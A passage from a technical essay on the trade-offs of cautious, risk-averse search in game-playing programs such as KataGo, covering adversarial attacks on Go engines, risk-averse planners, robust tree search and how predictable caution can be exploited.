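These figures leave out any benefit from the ensemble. Averaging four scores cancels some of the networks' individual errors, which makes each visit more accurate and recovers part of the lost strength. Four smaller networks, or four outputs that share most of one network, would also take less time. Using KataGo's existing estimate of its own error would require no additional networks. A fair comparison has to give both programs the same thinking time on the same hardware, because giving them the same number of visits would ignore the extra time an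 ensemble takes.

An ensemble also protects the program only if its members evaluate the dangerous positions differently. The adversary adapted to Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also highly effective against their convolutional network. If the same attack works on such different designs, four similar networks may all rate a ring of stones as safe with high confidence when it cannot be saved. The ensemble would then reduce the program's playing strength by several hundred points without detecting the danger.

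Slower search worsens a network's results much less against an adversary than against an ordinary opponent. The next table converts adversaries' win rates into Elo differences and shows how many points each network gained per doubling of its search. Because the attack breaks Elo's assumption that strength is transitive, these points measure only the change in a network's results against the adversary it faced.

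| Network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Network's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 39 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 54 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 37 |
| v9 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 30 |

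The figures for June 2022 and May 2023 are uncertain because the longer searches played only 50 and 40 games, but all five gains are well below the 111 to 200 points per doubling in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that each network needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. A program that gives up visits for better judgment of rings may therefore gain on balance against adversaries while losing heavily to ordinary opponents.

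### How many games a test needs

A cheap form of caution might cost only 10 Elo, which is hard to detect. A 10-point disadvantage lowers the expected score from 50% to about 48.6%, a difference d of 0.0144. If there are no draws, the usual approximation for the number of games is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / d²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single game between nearly equal players, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 9,500 games. A test of 4,600 games, which brings the margin of error down to 10 points, would miss a true 10-point loss about half the time.

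| Loss to detect | Expected score | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 107 Elo | 35.1% | about 90 |
| 30 Elo | 45.7% | about 1,060 |
| 10 Elo | 48.6% | about 9,500 |
| 5 Elo | 49.3% | about 38,000 |

Wang and colleagues' matches of 1,000 games were therefore just about long enough to detect the loss of strength from their passing rule. Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many games. At 250 moves per game and 4,096 visits per move, 9,500 games take almost ten billion visits. A developer could use less compute by testing at 100 visits per move, but the penalty might change different moves at that setting, so the loss of strength might not match the loss at 4,096.

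Measuring protection against adversaries takes fewer games because the differences are so large. A fall in the adversary's win rate from 97% to 59% would show up clearly in 50 games. Most of the computing goes into training a new adversary against the cautious program. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much computing as training the defended networks, and the last adversary alone took about 1,000 GPU-days.

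## Average and worst-case results of risk-averse planners

The Go defences left the search almost unchanged. Other researchers have tested cautious searches directly, but in mazes, betting games and similar tasks, where the danger comes from bad luck or a wrong model instead of an opponent. They report worst-case results more often than averages, so readers sometimes have to use the rules of the task to work out how much caution lowers the average.

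### Storing a distribution for every move

An ordinary tree search stores one average per move, so it can't distinguish a sure payoff of 5 from an even chance of 10 or 0. The two algorithms of Trinh and colleagues store a distribution of results instead. CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) keeps counters for fixed values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and counts each new result under the nearest value. PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) stores the results themselves, each with a count. When its list is full, it merges the two closest values into their weighted average.

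To select a move during the search, both algorithms draw random weights for the stored values, centred on the stored frequencies. They use these weights to compute each move's CVaR (the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes), then add a bonus that is larger for less-visited moves. The value of a position is the average of its moves' CVaRs, weighted by visits, and only this average passes up the tree. When the search ends, the program plays the move whose stored distribution has the highest CVaR.

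CATSO's counters start at one instead of zero, which also penalizes moves with few visits. Suppose there are eleven counters, for payoffs from 0 to 10, and τ is 0.25. After nine visits to a move that always yields 5, the counts add up to 20. The lowest quarter of them are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the CVaR is 2. After 89 visits it is 4.4. The bonus offsets this penalty during the search, but the final choice of move doesn't include it.

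Choosing the sure 5 over the gamble does not lower the program's average result, because both choices average 5. But the gamble's CVaR is 0 at any τ up to 0.5, so the program would also choose a sure 1 over the gamble, which would lower its average by 4. At a higher τ, the CVaR is 10 − 5/τ. When τ is 0.8, the CVaR is 3.75, so the program gives up at most 1.25 on average to avoid the gamble.

### What CATSO and PATSO gave up

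Trinh and colleagues compared their algorithms with UCT, a standard tree search, and with two UCT variants on five tasks. They ran each algorithm 50 times per task, with 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per run, and tested the resulting choices in 200 plays. The table shows the average result in the worst fraction τ of those plays, and how many of the 200 ended in a disaster such as bankruptcy or a fall. The two variants did about as well as UCT.

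| Task | τ | UCT, worst plays | CATSO, worst plays | PATSO, worst plays | Disasters (UCT / CATSO / PATSO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 0.25 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 119.8 / 0 / 0 |
| Route planning | 0.05 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 / 3.4 / 0 |
| Shortcut past a cliff | 0.05 | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 / 0 / 0 |
| Betting game | 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 / 2.0 / 8.5 |
| Guarded maze | 0.25 | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 | 61.7 / 1.3 / 0 |

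The paper gives no average returns and says only that the ordinary searches "remain competitive on expected return". For some tasks, readers can estimate from the rules roughly how much average return the risk-averse planners gave up.

In the treasure task, the planner can take a certain reward of 2 or enter a branch that yields 500 with probability 0.40 and −10 otherwise. UCT failed in 60% of its test plays, the rate expected if it always went for the treasure. Its average was therefore about 194, ignoring any discount for delay. CATSO and PATSO took the 2, which lowered their average by about 192 but improved the worst quarter of outcomes by 12. A larger treasure would make no difference at this τ, because the worst quarter of outcomes are all failures. The treasure would have the higher CVaR only if τ were above about 0.61.

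Risk aversion lowered the average score much less in the cliff task. Reaching the goal earns 5 points, each step loses 1 and a fall loses 20. UCT fell in about 4% of plays, so it can't have averaged more than about 4 points. CATSO and PATSO scored 0 even in their worst plays, so their averages were at most about 4 points lower than UCT's.

In route planning, avoiding risk sometimes doesn't worsen the average result. Suppose each step on a highway costs 1, 2 or 10, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of 4.8. A street costs 2, 3 or 5 with the same probabilities, for an average of 3.4, and a lane always costs 4. Choosing streets over highways improves both the average and the worst case, but choosing lanes over streets lowers the worst case from 5 to 4 while raising the average by 0.6 per step.

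PATSO's result of −28.2 is close to the score for seven steps on lanes. Seven steps on streets would score −23.8 on average and about −31.1 in the worst twentieth of plays, which is close to UCT's result. If the two planners took such routes, PATSO scored about 4 points lower than UCT on average and about 3 points higher in the worst plays. CATSO did hardly better than UCT here. It estimated the CVaR at the start more accurately than PATSO (an error of 1.4 instead of 5.1) but chose worse routes.

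Trinh and colleagues considered only values of τ from 0.05 to 0.25, all of which are very cautious. Their results therefore don't show whether a milder setting, such as 0.8, would have prevented most of the disasters with a smaller loss of playing strength.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

A planner can also fail because its simulator has the wrong probabilities. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search designed for this problem. The search counts how often each result follows an action, then assigns the action its lowest expected value under any set of probabilities within a distance ρ of the observed frequencies. It still uses an optimistic bonus to guide exploration.

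They prove that the error in the root's value estimate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. This matches the best known rate for ordinary tree search, so they conclude that robustness need not slow convergence. But robust and ordinary search converge to different values.

Suppose a planner can take a guaranteed 0.50 or a gamble that wins 60% of the time in the simulator. If the robust search allows that probability to be wrong by 0.20, the gamble's robust value is 0.40. With a hundred times as many simulations, the estimate gets ten times closer to 0.40, and the planner becomes more likely to take the guaranteed 0.50. If the simulator is right, the planner loses an average of 0.10 by declining the gamble, and searching longer does not reduce that loss.

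Two searches whose errors shrink at the same rate can still differ in speed. If the robust search's error were twice as large as the ordinary search's at every number of simulations, it would need four times as many simulations to match it. Dam and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how the error depends on the number of actions or the depth of the tree. Finding the worst probabilities also adds some computation to every backup.

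### Betting everything as the cautious choice

One test is a betting game. The player starts with 5 units, can stake any whole number of them on each bet, and wins on reaching 10. Two simple strategies are to stake everything on one bet and to bet one unit at a time. Betting one unit at a time wins the game with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)⁵), where p is the chance of winning each bet.

| Chance of winning each bet | Stake everything once | One unit at a time |
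|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.9% |

Many small bets let a player's advantage build up if the odds are favourable. Otherwise they let the losses build up, and no strategy does better than staking everything, so a planner that guards against its odds being worse than they look should make the boldest bet.

Dam and colleagues gave the planner a p of 0.6 and varied the true p from 0.2 to 0.8, with five values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9. The more cautious planners won more often than the less cautious ones when the true odds were worse than assumed, and less often otherwise. This matches the pattern in the table if the cautious planners made larger bets. When the true p is below 0.5, smaller bets win less often than a single large one, so they can't explain the success of robust planning there. Dam and colleagues nevertheless attribute its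 success in this game to smaller bets.

### A gain even with the correct model

In their other main test, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in it. When it slips, it moves randomly. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal after 4,000 simulations, using either an ordinary search or the robust search with the Wasserstein distance (ρ = 0.5), which did best overall. Each search planned either with the correct chance of slipping or as if the agent never slipped.

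| True chance of slipping | Ordinary, correct model | Robust, correct model | Ordinary, no slipping assumed | Robust, no slipping assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 68% | 85% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 32% | 71% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 34% | 45% |

The robust search did far better with the correct model. Dam and colleagues suggest that it may have encouraged more reliable decisions, but that can't be the whole explanation. With a correct model and enough simulations, an ordinary search finds the plan with the best average result, so no cautious search can beat its average. The ordinary search in this test fell far short of that average, since at a true slip rate of 0.3 it succeeded 10% of the time with the correct model and 71% with the wrong one.

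The ordinary search evidently needed more than 4,000 simulations to plan well when the simulated agent kept slipping, and part of the robust search's advantage may come from compensating for this weakness. A fairer test would increase the number of simulations until the ordinary search stopped improving.

### Optimism while learning

A program can also apply caution while it learns. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, trained simulated robots to move while an adversary pushed them. Their method uses no tree search. Five networks estimate the value of each action, and the robot learns from

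μ + β · σ

where μ is the average of the five estimates and σ their standard deviation. The factor β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19, so training is always optimistic about uncertain actions, though less so over time.

They compared this optimistic rule with three pessimistic ones. One subtracts a multiple of σ that shrinks during training, another subtracts a multiple that grows, and the last takes the lowest of the five estimates. They then varied properties such as the robots' mass and friction and measured the average return without an adversary. The optimistic rule had the highest average return on all four tasks.

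Wu and colleagues think that pessimism makes the robot reject good actions, so it gets too little data about them to correct its estimates. A similar effect may explain why LCB slows KataGo's training even though it helps in matches. The experiment gives a reason to avoid pessimism in training, but it doesn't show whether a trained program should choose its moves cautiously.

Wu and colleagues measured the worst case by freezing each trained robot and training a new adversary against it. Robots trained with UACER scored higher than those trained with QARL, the method it builds on, in all four tasks. The relative gap was widest for a hopping robot, with a return of 97 against 9, and narrowest for a running one, with 313 against 293. In a task that involves swinging up a pole, UACER averaged 335 and QARL 111. QARL's results there varied so much that some of its five training runs probably failed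 to learn the task at all.

But Wu and colleagues didn't run this test on the pessimistic versions. UACER also uses more networks than QARL and makes them more varied, so the gain against new adversaries may not come from optimism.

### Searching past a wrong evaluation

A program can also deal with a wrong evaluation by searching further, without avoiding uncertain moves. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025), an AlphaZero-style agent learned to cross a maze with two walls, each with one gap. The researchers then moved the gaps and tested the agent without retraining it, so its network often favoured routes that were now blocked.

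A standard search is slow to detect such a change. Walking into a wall leaves the agent in place, and the only penalty is the delay, which multiplies the value by 0.95 per step. Suppose the network values the blocked route at 0.80 and a real detour is worth 0.50. The search has to simulate ten bumps in a row before the blocked route's value falls below the detour's.

Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. They set the exploration constant to zero, so the search follows its best estimate until that estimate falls. They kept the relevant part of the tree from one move to the next, and they removed any branch that returned to a position already on the same path. The new version had a higher average return than standard AlphaZero in every changed maze. In the two mazes with both gaps reversed, it succeeded with small searches, while standard AlphaZero did badly even with much larger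 ones.

Most of this gain depended on removing loops. Without loop removal, the return was close to zero in both reversed mazes at every search size tested. Go's rules already forbid most repeated positions, so a Go program has much less to gain from removing loops. The general idea may still apply to Go, since a deep search along a misjudged line would reveal the capture in a cyclic attack. But the search may have to go deeper than in a small maze, where walls are always close, because an adversary can make the line longer.

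The reasoning search of Song and colleagues scores doubtful steps again. This can correct a mistake that repeated scores reveal, but not one that the scoring network makes confidently every time.

### Comparing the experiments

The next table lists one or two results from each experiment that compared whole methods. Each pair of figures gives the new method's result first and the ordinary method's second.

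| Method | Degree of caution | Task and baseline | Average result | Worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATSO and PATSO | τ = 0.25 | Risky treasure, UCT | 2 against about 194 (calculated) | 2 against −10 |
| PATSO | τ = 0.05 | Route planning, UCT | about −28 against −24 (estimated) | −28.2 against −31.7 |
| Robust tree search | ρ = 0.5 | Frozen Lake planned for a slip rate of 0.3, ordinary search | 32% against 10% when the rate is correct | 20% against 7% when the true rate is 0.5 |
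| UACER | Optimistic, β from 1 to 0.19 | Walking robot, QARL | Higher under changed conditions | 342 against 254 with a new adversary |
| Modified AlphaZero | None | Changed mazes, standard AlphaZero | Higher in every maze | Not measured |

"Worst case" means something different in almost every row. For CATSO and PATSO it is bad luck under known probabilities, for the robust search it is a wrong model, and for UACER it is a trained adversary. A method that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

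Caution lowers the average when the program's estimates are right and the risky choice is better, as in the treasure task. It can raise the average when the estimates are wrong and the cautious choice depends less on them. In the betting game, the effect depends on how likely each value of p is. Staking everything wins 28 percentage points less often than betting one unit at a time if p is 0.6, and 28 points more often if p is 0.4. If both values are equally likely, either strategy wins half the time, so staking everything raises the worst case from 12% to 40% without lowering the average. But if p is 0.6 with a probability of 90%, staking everything wins 58% of the time and the small bets win about 81%, so the same improvement in the worst case lowers the average by 23 points.

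Ordinary Go games probably resemble the second case. KataGo's evaluator is right about most positions that ordinary opponents reach, so a program that is cautious everywhere will often reject the better move. To raise its average result, the program would have to be cautious mainly where its evaluator is wrong.

### Opponents who adapt

Chance doesn't respond to the player, so a planner can rely on rare events staying rare. In the cliff task, the agent has a 2% chance of being blown towards the cliff in a windy square. An opponent who controlled the wind could blow the agent off every time it entered one, so UCT's shortcut would always fail. PATSO and CATSO would still be safe if their routes avoid the windy squares.

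Risk-averse planners avoid the cliff only because their simulations include falls. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's search usually misses the capture, so the CVaR of the losing move would be about as high as its average at any τ.

The robust search accounts for hostile changes in the probabilities only up to the distance ρ. Suppose a program predicts its opponent's replies, and one reply with a predicted probability of 1% would turn a certain win into a loss. The ordinary average is 0.99. If ρ lets the probability of that reply rise by up to 0.5, the robust value is 0.49. If the opponent always plays that reply, the true value is 0.

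Setting ρ to 1 would give the correct value here, but it means assuming the worst reply everywhere. Tree search in Go already comes close to this, but when the evaluator scores the positions that follow incorrectly, the search can't identify which reply is dangerous.

The changed mazes have a similar limitation, because the gaps stay in place throughout each test. An opponent could wait until the agent had committed to one side and then close the gap. Tamassia and Böhmer note that keeping the old search tree might even be harmful if the maze continued to change.

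UACER's experiment is the closest of these to the tests on Go programs, because each new adversary trained against a robot that had already finished training. But the adversary could only apply forces up to a fixed limit, whereas a Go adversary can play any legal move and take a hundred moves to prepare a trap. A cautious program also needs to face new adversaries, as the defended Go networks did. Wu and colleagues could extend their experiment by training a new adversary against each pessimistic version and also reporting the return with no disturbance.

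## How passive or predictable play can be exploited

An opponent who knows that a program is cautious can exploit its caution. The opponent might collect the points the program gives up for safety, rely on it never playing a certain move, steer it away from good moves by making them look uncertain, or force it into positions it tries to avoid. So far, Go researchers have documented only one of these tactics, in an adversary that relied on a cautious rule about passing. The case for the others rests on argument, attacks against other kinds of neural network, and experience with robots and self-driving cars.

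### Safe moves when ahead

Programs that maximize their probability of winning often give up points when they are far ahead. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain this with a curve that converts a lead in points into a winning chance:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · L))

Here L is the predicted lead, and β increases with the certainty of that lead. If L is 20 and β is 0.5, the winning chance is 99.995%. A careless move that loses three points lowers it to 99.980%, a difference that noise in the search can easily hide. A program may also give up points deliberately. If a safe move loses three points but settles the last fight on the board and raises β to 1, the winning chance rises above 99.999%, so the program chooses it.

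Neither move does harm if the evaluation is right, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20. But a large lead protects against mistakes. Suppose the program makes three safe moves and its lead shrinks from 20 points to 11. If it has overlooked a capture worth 15 points, it loses a game it would have won with the original lead.

SAI, the program built by Morandin and colleagues, can reduce this problem by evaluating positions as if the leader had to give back some of its points. In the most extreme setting, it treats every game as even. The careless move in the example then lowers the estimated winning chance from 50% to 18%, a drop the search will detect. According to the paper, human validation showed that SAI played fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues report that people have still beaten SAI with the cyclic attack, but they don't say which setting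 SAI used.

KataGo limits these concessions by giving some weight to the score. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a term that the search adds to the value of the result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.4 for most of the main training run. On a 19-by-19 board, one extra point is worth about as much as 0.67 percentage points of winning chance, and ten extra points about as much as 6.2. Each point counts for less when the score is uncertain. If KataGo puts its winning chance at 99.9%, a safe move can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so it isn't worth giving up even one point for. In a close game, KataGo will still give up points for safety. The curve flattens at both ends, and no gain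 in points can outweigh more than 20 percentage points of winning chance.

Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. The term doesn't help when the network predicts the wrong score. Wang and colleagues studied 250 games in which KataGo played without search against their first adversary, which won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After its last move, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

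In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of this attack, one commenter suggested that a stronger preference for points would have made KataGo capture the adversary's remaining stones before passing. Another replied that KataGo already prefers larger wins, and that capturing stones it already counts as dead gains nothing under these scoring rules. The reply seems right, because a stronger preference for points wouldn't correct a wrong score.

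With errors this large, a few points given up for safety would rarely decide the game. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who learned the cyclic attack, beat a strong KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional would win practically every time against any opponent with that advantage. Programs do give up points when ahead, but no known attack depends on this habit.

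A program that maximizes its winning chance also takes more risks when it is behind. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu described a choice between a simple move that loses by about four points and a complicated one that loses by 20 on average but sometimes wins. Such a program chooses the complicated move. An adversary might therefore benefit from giving KataGo a huge estimated lead, because KataGo then has no reason to start a fight that could disrupt the trap. The cyclic adversary's games are consistent with this, but the adversary also plays badly, which would give KataGo a large lead anyway.

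### Rules an opponent can rely on

Wang and colleagues' ban on early passes stopped the passing attack, which lost all 1,600 games against the protected network. The ban also helped against a much cruder opponent, which placed stones at random as near the edge of the board as it could. This opponent won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but did badly against the version with the ban.

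The cyclic adversary trained against the protected version, so its attack might have depended on the ban. Wang and colleagues tested this at 4,096 visits per move, and the adversary won 95.7% of games with the ban and 97.3% without it. In this case, the cautious rule fixed one weakness and apparently didn't create another.

A different rule about passing did help an adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained the stall-adversary against v9, the final network from their nine rounds of adversarial training. It passes for its first few moves, then uses a cyclic attack. It won 91% of its games when v9 used 512 visits per move, but only 5% at 4,096. Wu estimates that passing on the first move loses 13 to 15 points, so an ordinary opponent would have no reason to do it.

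When the stall-adversary plays Black and passes on an empty board, v9 could win at once by passing in reply, because two passes in a row end the game and komi gives White the win. A KataGo setting called conservativePass stops v9 from doing this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black.

The rule protects the adversary's opening, but the adversary still wins only if v9 misjudges the ring after the passes. With 4,096 visits, v9 usually wins. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary would probably have found another cyclic attack if they had trained it with the setting off. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because another of their adversaries, which used a different kind of ring, also won most of its games against v9 at 512 visits.

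Such rules often exist for good reasons. In *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a thread on a Go server's forum, a poster announced a planned KataGo option to assume that passes can't end the game. The option was meant for analysing human games, because KataGo had been applying computer rules that differ from the ones people use. The conservativePass setting seems to serve a similar purpose. It is reasonable for analysis, but an opponent can exploit it in a match.

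Training is good at finding fixed rules, because an adversary that discovers one by chance wins more games and learns to use it again. Another of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries learned to drag out games with ko fights, in which the players take turns recapturing a stone. Many of these games reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training software scored the unfinished board. The researchers started counting such games as losses for the adversary, and the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. They eliminated the rest by penalizing them more heavily than any ordinary defeat. An adversary could find a cautious rule in the same way, although this limit was part of the training setup and had nothing to do with caution in KataGo.

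### Steering a program with uncertainty

An opponent can also exploit a penalty on uncertain moves. Suppose a program has a winning chance of 0.78 and the opponent invades its territory. The invasion is unsound, and if the program fights back, its winning chance rises to 0.80. But the fight is complicated, so this estimate has an error of 0.15. If the program gives up some territory instead, its winning chance falls to 0.70, with an error of 0.02.

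Under the rule m − k·s with k = 1, fighting scores 0.65 and giving way scores 0.68, so the program gives way. This raises the opponent's winning chance by 0.08, when the invasion should have lowered it by 0.02. Three such invasions would lower the program's winning chance from 0.78 to 0.54.

The program gives way whenever k times the difference in errors (0.13) is larger than the difference in estimates (0.10), which happens for any k above about 0.77. The opponent therefore doesn't need to mislead the program about who is winning. Invasions work well for this because resisting tends to start a fight, while giving way tends to end one.

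Ordinary opponents also make unsound invasions, so part of this weakness would show up as lower Elo in normal matches. An adversary could do more damage by looking for such moves on purpose. If it can run the program's network on any position, it can also read the network's estimate of its own error and search for moves that raise that estimate.

Ko fights might be a good way to exploit a cautious program. In one game examined by Wang and colleagues, KataGo's predicted winning chance changed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. KataGo's estimate of its own error may be large where its evaluations swing like this. An opponent might be able to use such fights to drive a cautious program away from good moves, but this is conjecture.

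In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to images that left an image-recognition network's accuracy intact but made it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The attack worked on the network's ordinary confidence score, on ensembles of several networks, and on confidence estimates made by switching off random parts of a network. One version needed no knowledge of the target network.

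*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda et al., 2023) extended this to more methods and to networks that label every part of an image. Attacks aimed only at the uncertainty estimate changed it more than attacks that also tried to cause wrong answers.

If an opponent could do the same to a Go program, the program would penalize good moves but not bad ones. But a Go player has far less freedom than someone who can change every pixel of an image, because the player can make only one legal move per turn and loses points with each wasted move.

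Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, which compared Go programs on altered positions. They argue that the altered positions imply KataGo has just chosen a poor move, and that an attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win. Nobody appears to have attacked a Go program's uncertainty penalty through legal play, so the results on images show only that uncertainty estimates can be fragile.

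### Avoiding positions without understanding them

Wang and colleagues say that search might help KataGo only by making it build fewer rings. They compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they can't tell which mushrooms are dangerous.

They tested this by starting from positions where the ring was already on the board and KataGo had one last chance to win, so a tendency to avoid rings could no longer help. In the ten positions described earlier, longer searches usually found a correct move. They also tested six in which the capture came only three moves after the last chance. KataGo missed the right move in all six with 5,000 visits and found it in five with 500,000. In the remaining position, it still missed the move with one million visits but found it with 2.5 million.

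More search therefore improves KataGo's judgment, at least when the trap is short. An uncertainty penalty by itself would only make the program avoid rings, not play them better.

Avoiding rings is a problem if the opponent can force a position where completing one is the best move. Pelrine did this in one of his wins against KataGo at 100,000 visits. A program that avoids rings would have had to play a worse move there.

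Suppose a program subtracts 0.05 from the value of any move that completes a ring. If completing the ring is better than the alternatives by 0.03, the program plays another move and loses 0.03. If it is better by 0.08, the program completes the ring and faces the same danger as it would without the penalty. An opponent who can set up such positions without giving up much benefits either way.

A player who understands the attack doesn't have this problem. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can capture the group inside the ring before the ring is captured. This is easy because the inner group has few liberties and can't escape. A player who knows this can complete the ring when that is the best move and then deal with the threat.

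Avoidance also fails if the program checks for the wrong signs. In the nine rounds of training, most adversaries placed a group early and let the network surround it. Others built their own territory and let the network come in and cut off a group at its edge. One attack on KataGo's official networks, in which KataGo gives away two stones, doesn't involve a ring.

But an opponent can't always force a ring. The original cyclic adversary set up rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12. On a full-sized board, a program that avoided rings might escape many attacks and lose little strength in ordinary games. To test this, researchers would need to train a new adversary against such a program and count how often it still created a ring.

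### Cautious robots and cars

Robots that move among people can also become too cautious to do their job. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once a dense crowd is complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Better predictions of each person's path don't solve this, because people moving independently might leave no gap. Pedestrians get through crowds by making room for one another, so Trautman and Krause built this cooperation into the robot's predictions.

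*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 robot runs through real crowds. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner tested. Assuming that nobody will make room can therefore make a robot in a crowd less safe as well as slower. Relying on cooperation wouldn't work in Go, because a Go opponent has no reason to cooperate.

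*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the road as a game of chicken. Pedestrians normally hesitate because a human driver might not stop. The paper's theoretical prediction is that if self-driving cars always stop, pedestrians can take advantage by stepping out in front of them with little risk, and the cars may become slow and unattractive in busy cities.

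Driverless taxis also provide some evidence that predictable behaviour can be exploited. *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (NPR, 2023) reported that protesters in San Francisco were disabling the taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Like the stall-adversary, the protesters exploited a fixed response in the cars that was easy to trigger.

Cautious self-driving cars can get stuck without anyone trying to exploit them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo said that its cars can cross such junctions but sometimes request confirmation from staff, and that the power cut caused a surge in these requests.

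These cases show that people exploit predictable caution when they have little to lose by it. The caution may still have been right, because a car that fails to stop can kill someone. The worst that can happen when a Go program takes a risk is that it loses the game, so there is less reason to accept caution that opponents can exploit.

### Making caution harder to exploit

A designer could limit these weaknesses by penalizing only large errors, capping how much value the program may give up, or making its choices partly random. Nobody appears to have tested these changes in a cautious Go program, so the case for them rests mostly on worked examples.

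With a threshold T, the program subtracts k·max(0, s − T), so only the part of the error above T counts. In the invasion example, with k at 1 and T at 0.10, fighting scores 0.75 and giving way scores 0.70, so the program fights. To make it give way, the opponent would now have to raise the fight's error above 0.20. In positions where no move's error exceeds 0.10, the penalty is zero, so caution should also weaken the program less in ordinary games.

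The penalty should grow gradually above the threshold. If the program instead subtracted the full k·s as soon as s passed 0.10, a tiny increase in uncertainty could lower a move's score by 0.10. An opponent could learn to raise the uncertainty of good moves just past the threshold.

A cap on how much estimated value the program can give up works even if the opponent can raise the uncertainty without limit. The program first discards every move whose estimated value is more than, say, 0.03 below the best, then applies the penalty to the rest. In the invasion example, giving way is 0.10 below fighting, so the program discards it and fights, however uncertain the fight is.

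Even with a cap, caution can help in a position the network misjudges. If KataGo puts dozens of moves within 0.01 of a 99% winning chance, a move that saves the ring may well be one of them. The cap would allow that move, but the program will choose it only if its error estimates favour it over the others.

Small losses can still add up over many moves. A limit on the total loss for the whole game, such as 0.05, would prevent this, at least by the program's own estimates. An opponent could deliberately make the program use up this allowance and then attack, but from then on the program would play exactly as it would without caution.

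Random choices make it harder for the opponent to calculate which threats will work. If the program draws k at random between 0 and 1 before each game, it gives way to the invasion in about 23% of games. The opponent gains 0.08 in those games and loses 0.02 in the rest, for an average gain of only 0.003. A fixed k of 0.5 would do better against this invasion, because the program would always fight. But an opponent who knew k was 0.5 could look for an invasion with slightly more uncertainty, which would work every time.

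Less predictable moves would probably do little against the cyclic attack, because the adversary wins most of its games even though it predicts KataGo's replies without simulating any search. Better prediction does help it somewhat. Wang and colleagues looked at 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, of which the adversary lost nine. In five of those nine, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the team let it simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, although one required simulating 100,000 visits for each of KataGo's replies.

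Switching at random between different networks would change more than individual moves, and an adversary trained against one network may rarely beat another. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another strong program. But the networks would all need to be about equally strong, or the program would lose Elo whenever it used a weaker one. An adversary could also train against the whole group. The final adversary from Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds could beat all nine defended networks.

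## Whether competition keeps cautious search out of use

Developers who compete on strength usually judge a change by how many games it wins against an earlier version. Those games almost never contain the attacks that a cautious search is meant to guard against, so a cautious search that gives up even a little strength starts at a disadvantage. The size of this disadvantage depends on the rules for accepting changes, and the developers of the chess program Stockfish publish theirs in detail.

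### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish is an open-source engine that volunteers improve through small changes called patches. A system called Fishtest plays the patched version against the current one on many contributors' computers. If a patch changes how the engine plays, it normally has to pass two tests under the rules in Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. The first uses short games (10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move), and the second uses games six times as long. A patch that passes both can still be rejected if it makes the code much more complex without bringing a big benefit.

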